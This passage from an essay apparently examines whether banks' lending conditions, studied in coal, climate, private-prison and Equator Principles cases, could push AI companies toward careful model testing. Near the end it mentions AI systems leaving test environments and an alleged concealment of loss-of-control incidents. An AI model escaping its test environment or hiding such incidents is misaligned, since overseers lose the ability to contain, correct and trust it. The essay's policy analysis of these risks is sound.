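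There are reasons to be cautious about these results. Three years is a short time to replace a steel mill's furnaces. The effect on debt also lost statistical significance when Kacperczyk and Peydró controlled for changes within narrow industries, although its size stayed similar.

Still, the committed banks cut credit most for heavy emitters that had themselves promised to reduce emissions, which should worry a lender that hopes to improve its tenants' conduct. The banks may have been right not to believe those promises, but a company that expects to lose its loan whether or not it improves has little reason to improve. So a lender that wants an AI company to test its models carefully has to be willing to lend to it if it does.

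The coal policies may have worked better because the banks that adopted them had supplied 60% of the coal industry's debt financing. In Kacperczyk and Peydró's sample, the committed banks made up only about 7.5% of a company's lenders on average. The figures aren't directly comparable, since one is a share of debt and the other a share of lenders, but the gap is large. The coal policies also banned particular kinds of loans, whereas a bank that makes a general promise to follow climate science can decide for itself what that promise means.

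### When another lender takes over

Some borrowers find new lenders. Green and Vallee describe a 2023 study by Sachdeva and colleagues, which found that companies that lost their banks during Operation Choke Point fully replaced the lost credit. Green and Vallee attribute this to how few banks were involved.

Rules that apply only to some lenders can also shift lending to the others. In Brazil, a 2017 policy made large banks include social and environmental risks when they assessed how much capital they needed. Those banks moved credit away from the riskiest sectors, while smaller, exempt banks lent more to them. If large banks started to screen AI tenants, private credit funds could similarly lend more to the projects those banks avoided.

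Some companies can't switch lenders so easily. *Banking on Carbon* (Ivanov, Kruttli and Watugala, 2023) examined lending to companies affected by cap-and-trade policy, which makes polluters hold permits for their emissions. High-emission companies got shorter loans at higher interest rates, and more of their lenders were shadow banks (non-bank lenders such as investment funds). The effects were concentrated among private companies, while companies listed on the stock market were largely unaffected. A listed AI company might likewise find it easier than a private one to ignore a bank's conditions.

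Private prisons are a less studied case. In 2019, JPMorgan Chase, Bank of America and several other banks announced that they would stop financing companies that run private prisons and detention centers. CoreCivic, one of the largest operators, kept borrowing but at higher interest rates. It sold bonds at 4.75% in 2017 and at 8.25% in 2021.

The banks' departure probably explains only part of that increase. In January 2021, President Biden ordered the Justice Department not to renew its contracts with private prisons, which gave any investor a reason to worry about being repaid. It's unclear whether the banks' decisions affected how the companies treated prisoners, and at least one bank, Bank of America, later tried to win back a private-prison company.

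### What the Equator Principles changed

The coal and climate studies tested what happens when banks withdraw credit. A lender to AI data centers would probably try something closer to the Equator Principles, under which a bank makes the loan but attaches conditions.

Borrowers seem to benefit from lenders' conditions. *The impact of equator principles on project loans* (Power and Tandja-M., 2025) found that borrowers from banks that had adopted the principles paid lower interest rates and attracted more lenders. One explanation is that accepting a stricter bank's conditions signals to others that the project is well run. Careful borrowers might also be choosing these banks, though Power and Tandja-M. tried to allow for that. If AI lending worked the same way, a tenant might accept an outside audit without any threat from a bank, because the audit made the landlord's loan cheaper.

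The principles also changed the banks. *Banking on Sustainability*, a study of ABN AMRO, Barclays and Citigroup, found that all three had built the principles into their credit policies and staff training. But the study describes structural weaknesses in relying on a voluntary industry standard, and notes that some banks reported more completely than others. *Banking on the Equator* (2007), an earlier comparison of members and non-members, concluded that banks use membership to signal responsible conduct.

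The Equator Principles spread partly through shared loans. *Self-regulation in sustainable finance* (2019) analyzes 18,729 collaborations between financial institutions on projects from 2003 to 2014. Institutions under the most peer pressure from members were 33% more likely to join. Banks lend to data centers in groups too, so a questionnaire about AI tenants could spread from one bank to the next. Banks can also abandon a shared standard, and some left the Equator Principles in 2024.

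We can't tell from these findings whether a dam flooded fewer homes because its lender was a member. *Do Lenders Make Effective Regulators?*, a law-journal article about the principles, defines an effective standard as one that changes behavior in a way that serves its stated goals. Lower interest rates and better-trained loan officers don't meet that definition.

| Case | Did companies get less credit? | Did companies change? | Did new lenders take over? |
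| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Coal exit policies | Yes, 20% less new debt a year with more exposure | They shrank and closed more plants | Little sign of it |
| Mountaintop-removal policies | No significant fall | Mining didn't fall | Hardly needed |
| Banks' climate commitments | Yes, 5.5% less debt for heavier emitters | They shrank but got no cleaner | Only partly |
| Operation Choke Point | Not overall | Unclear | Yes, fully |
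| Private prisons | Several large banks left | Unclear | Bond investors kept lending, at higher rates |
| Equator Principles | No, members' borrowers got better terms | These studies don't measure it | Not applicable |

### What carries over to AI

The AI industry, like the coal industry, needs to borrow money. JPMorgan expects investment-grade corporate debt to provide more than $2.1 trillion for data centers over five years, and riskier bonds and loans to provide about $350 billion more, according to 高. If most lenders in these markets set similar conditions, AI companies would have trouble avoiding them.

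But AI borrowers are growing much faster than coal companies. OpenAI expected its yearly revenue to rise from $36 billion in 2026 to $350 billion in 2030. A bank that refuses such a customer gives up far more future business than one that refuses a coal mine, and the customer may soon need banks less. If the forecast turns out to be far too optimistic, lenders' influence would last longer.

Harm from AI is also harder to measure than carbon emissions. Kacperczyk and Peydró found that the effect of banks' commitments on a company's total debt depended on its direct emissions, but not on emissions from its purchased electricity or supply chain. They suggest this is because direct emissions are easiest to verify and attribute to one company. Lenders to AI companies would probably also respond to whatever they could count, such as reported incidents or completed audits, and would have much more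 trouble responding to a poorly designed safety test.

Computing work, unlike a coal plant, can be moved, so an AI company could shift a risky test from a building with strict loan terms to one without them. Green and Vallee cite research by Duchin and colleagues in which companies under environmental pressure similarly sold their polluting assets, and the pollution continued under new owners. A promise covering one building might therefore only change where the test happened, which a promise covering the whole company would prevent. Moving is harder when computing power is scarce, but an AI company that already rents a dozen data centers has many other places to run the test.

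The biggest difference is that a smaller AI company isn't necessarily safer. A coal company that burns 5% less coal emits about 5% less carbon dioxide, but an AI company with 5% less computing power could release its models just as carelessly. The companies Kacperczyk and Peydró studied became more profitable as they shrank, which suggests they dropped projects with lower or slower returns. At an AI company short of money, safety research might be one of those projects. People who want AI development to slow down would still see some benefit in less computing power, but a lender that wanted better testing would have to ask for it.

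Researchers would also have difficulty finding out whether lenders' conditions worked. Kacperczyk and Peydró had 2,216 companies to compare, but only a handful of companies develop the most capable AI models. If all of them improved their testing after banks started asking about it, the cause might be the banks, a new law or a frightening accident.

### Paperwork or disclosure

A lender's questions would probably lead most often to more paperwork. An AI company could hire people to write good answers while its researchers carried on as before. Kacperczyk and Peydró's results support this worry, since environmental ratings rose but emissions did not fall. A bank might even do harm by accepting the paperwork, because a landlord could then advertise that its tenant had passed a safety review.

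But some paperwork gives outsiders information they wouldn't otherwise have. California's complaint alleges that OpenAI had kept most of its loss-of-control incidents from the public. If a lender had asked for the total, OpenAI could have given it, refused or lied. Even a refusal would have been informative, and lying would have been legally risky. Under American law, it is a crime to knowingly make a false statement to a federally insured bank to influence a loan. That law generally wouldn't protect a private credit fund, which would have to rely on its contract and ordinary fraud law.

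However, the bank would usually have to keep the tenant's answers confidential, and if the rent looked safe, it might do nothing with them. The answers would matter more if they also reached someone with a reason to act, such as the tenant's board, a regulator or an insurer covering part of the loan. More than 70 insurers now offer credit insurance for project finance, according to The Korea Daily. Like banks, insurers care about repayment, but each one that asked the same questions would give the tenant more reason to answer.

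The value of the answers would depend on the questions. A company can give a good answer to "Describe your approach to safety" just by writing well. A better question is "How many times did your AI systems leave a test environment last year, and who outside the company checked that number?", because a company can't improve its answer to that through better writing alone.

An AI company could lower its number of reported incidents by looking for them less carefully. A lender that charged more for every reported incident would reward companies for not looking. It would do better to charge a company more for refusing to answer than for honestly giving a bad answer, and to ask how the company searches for incidents as well as how many it found.
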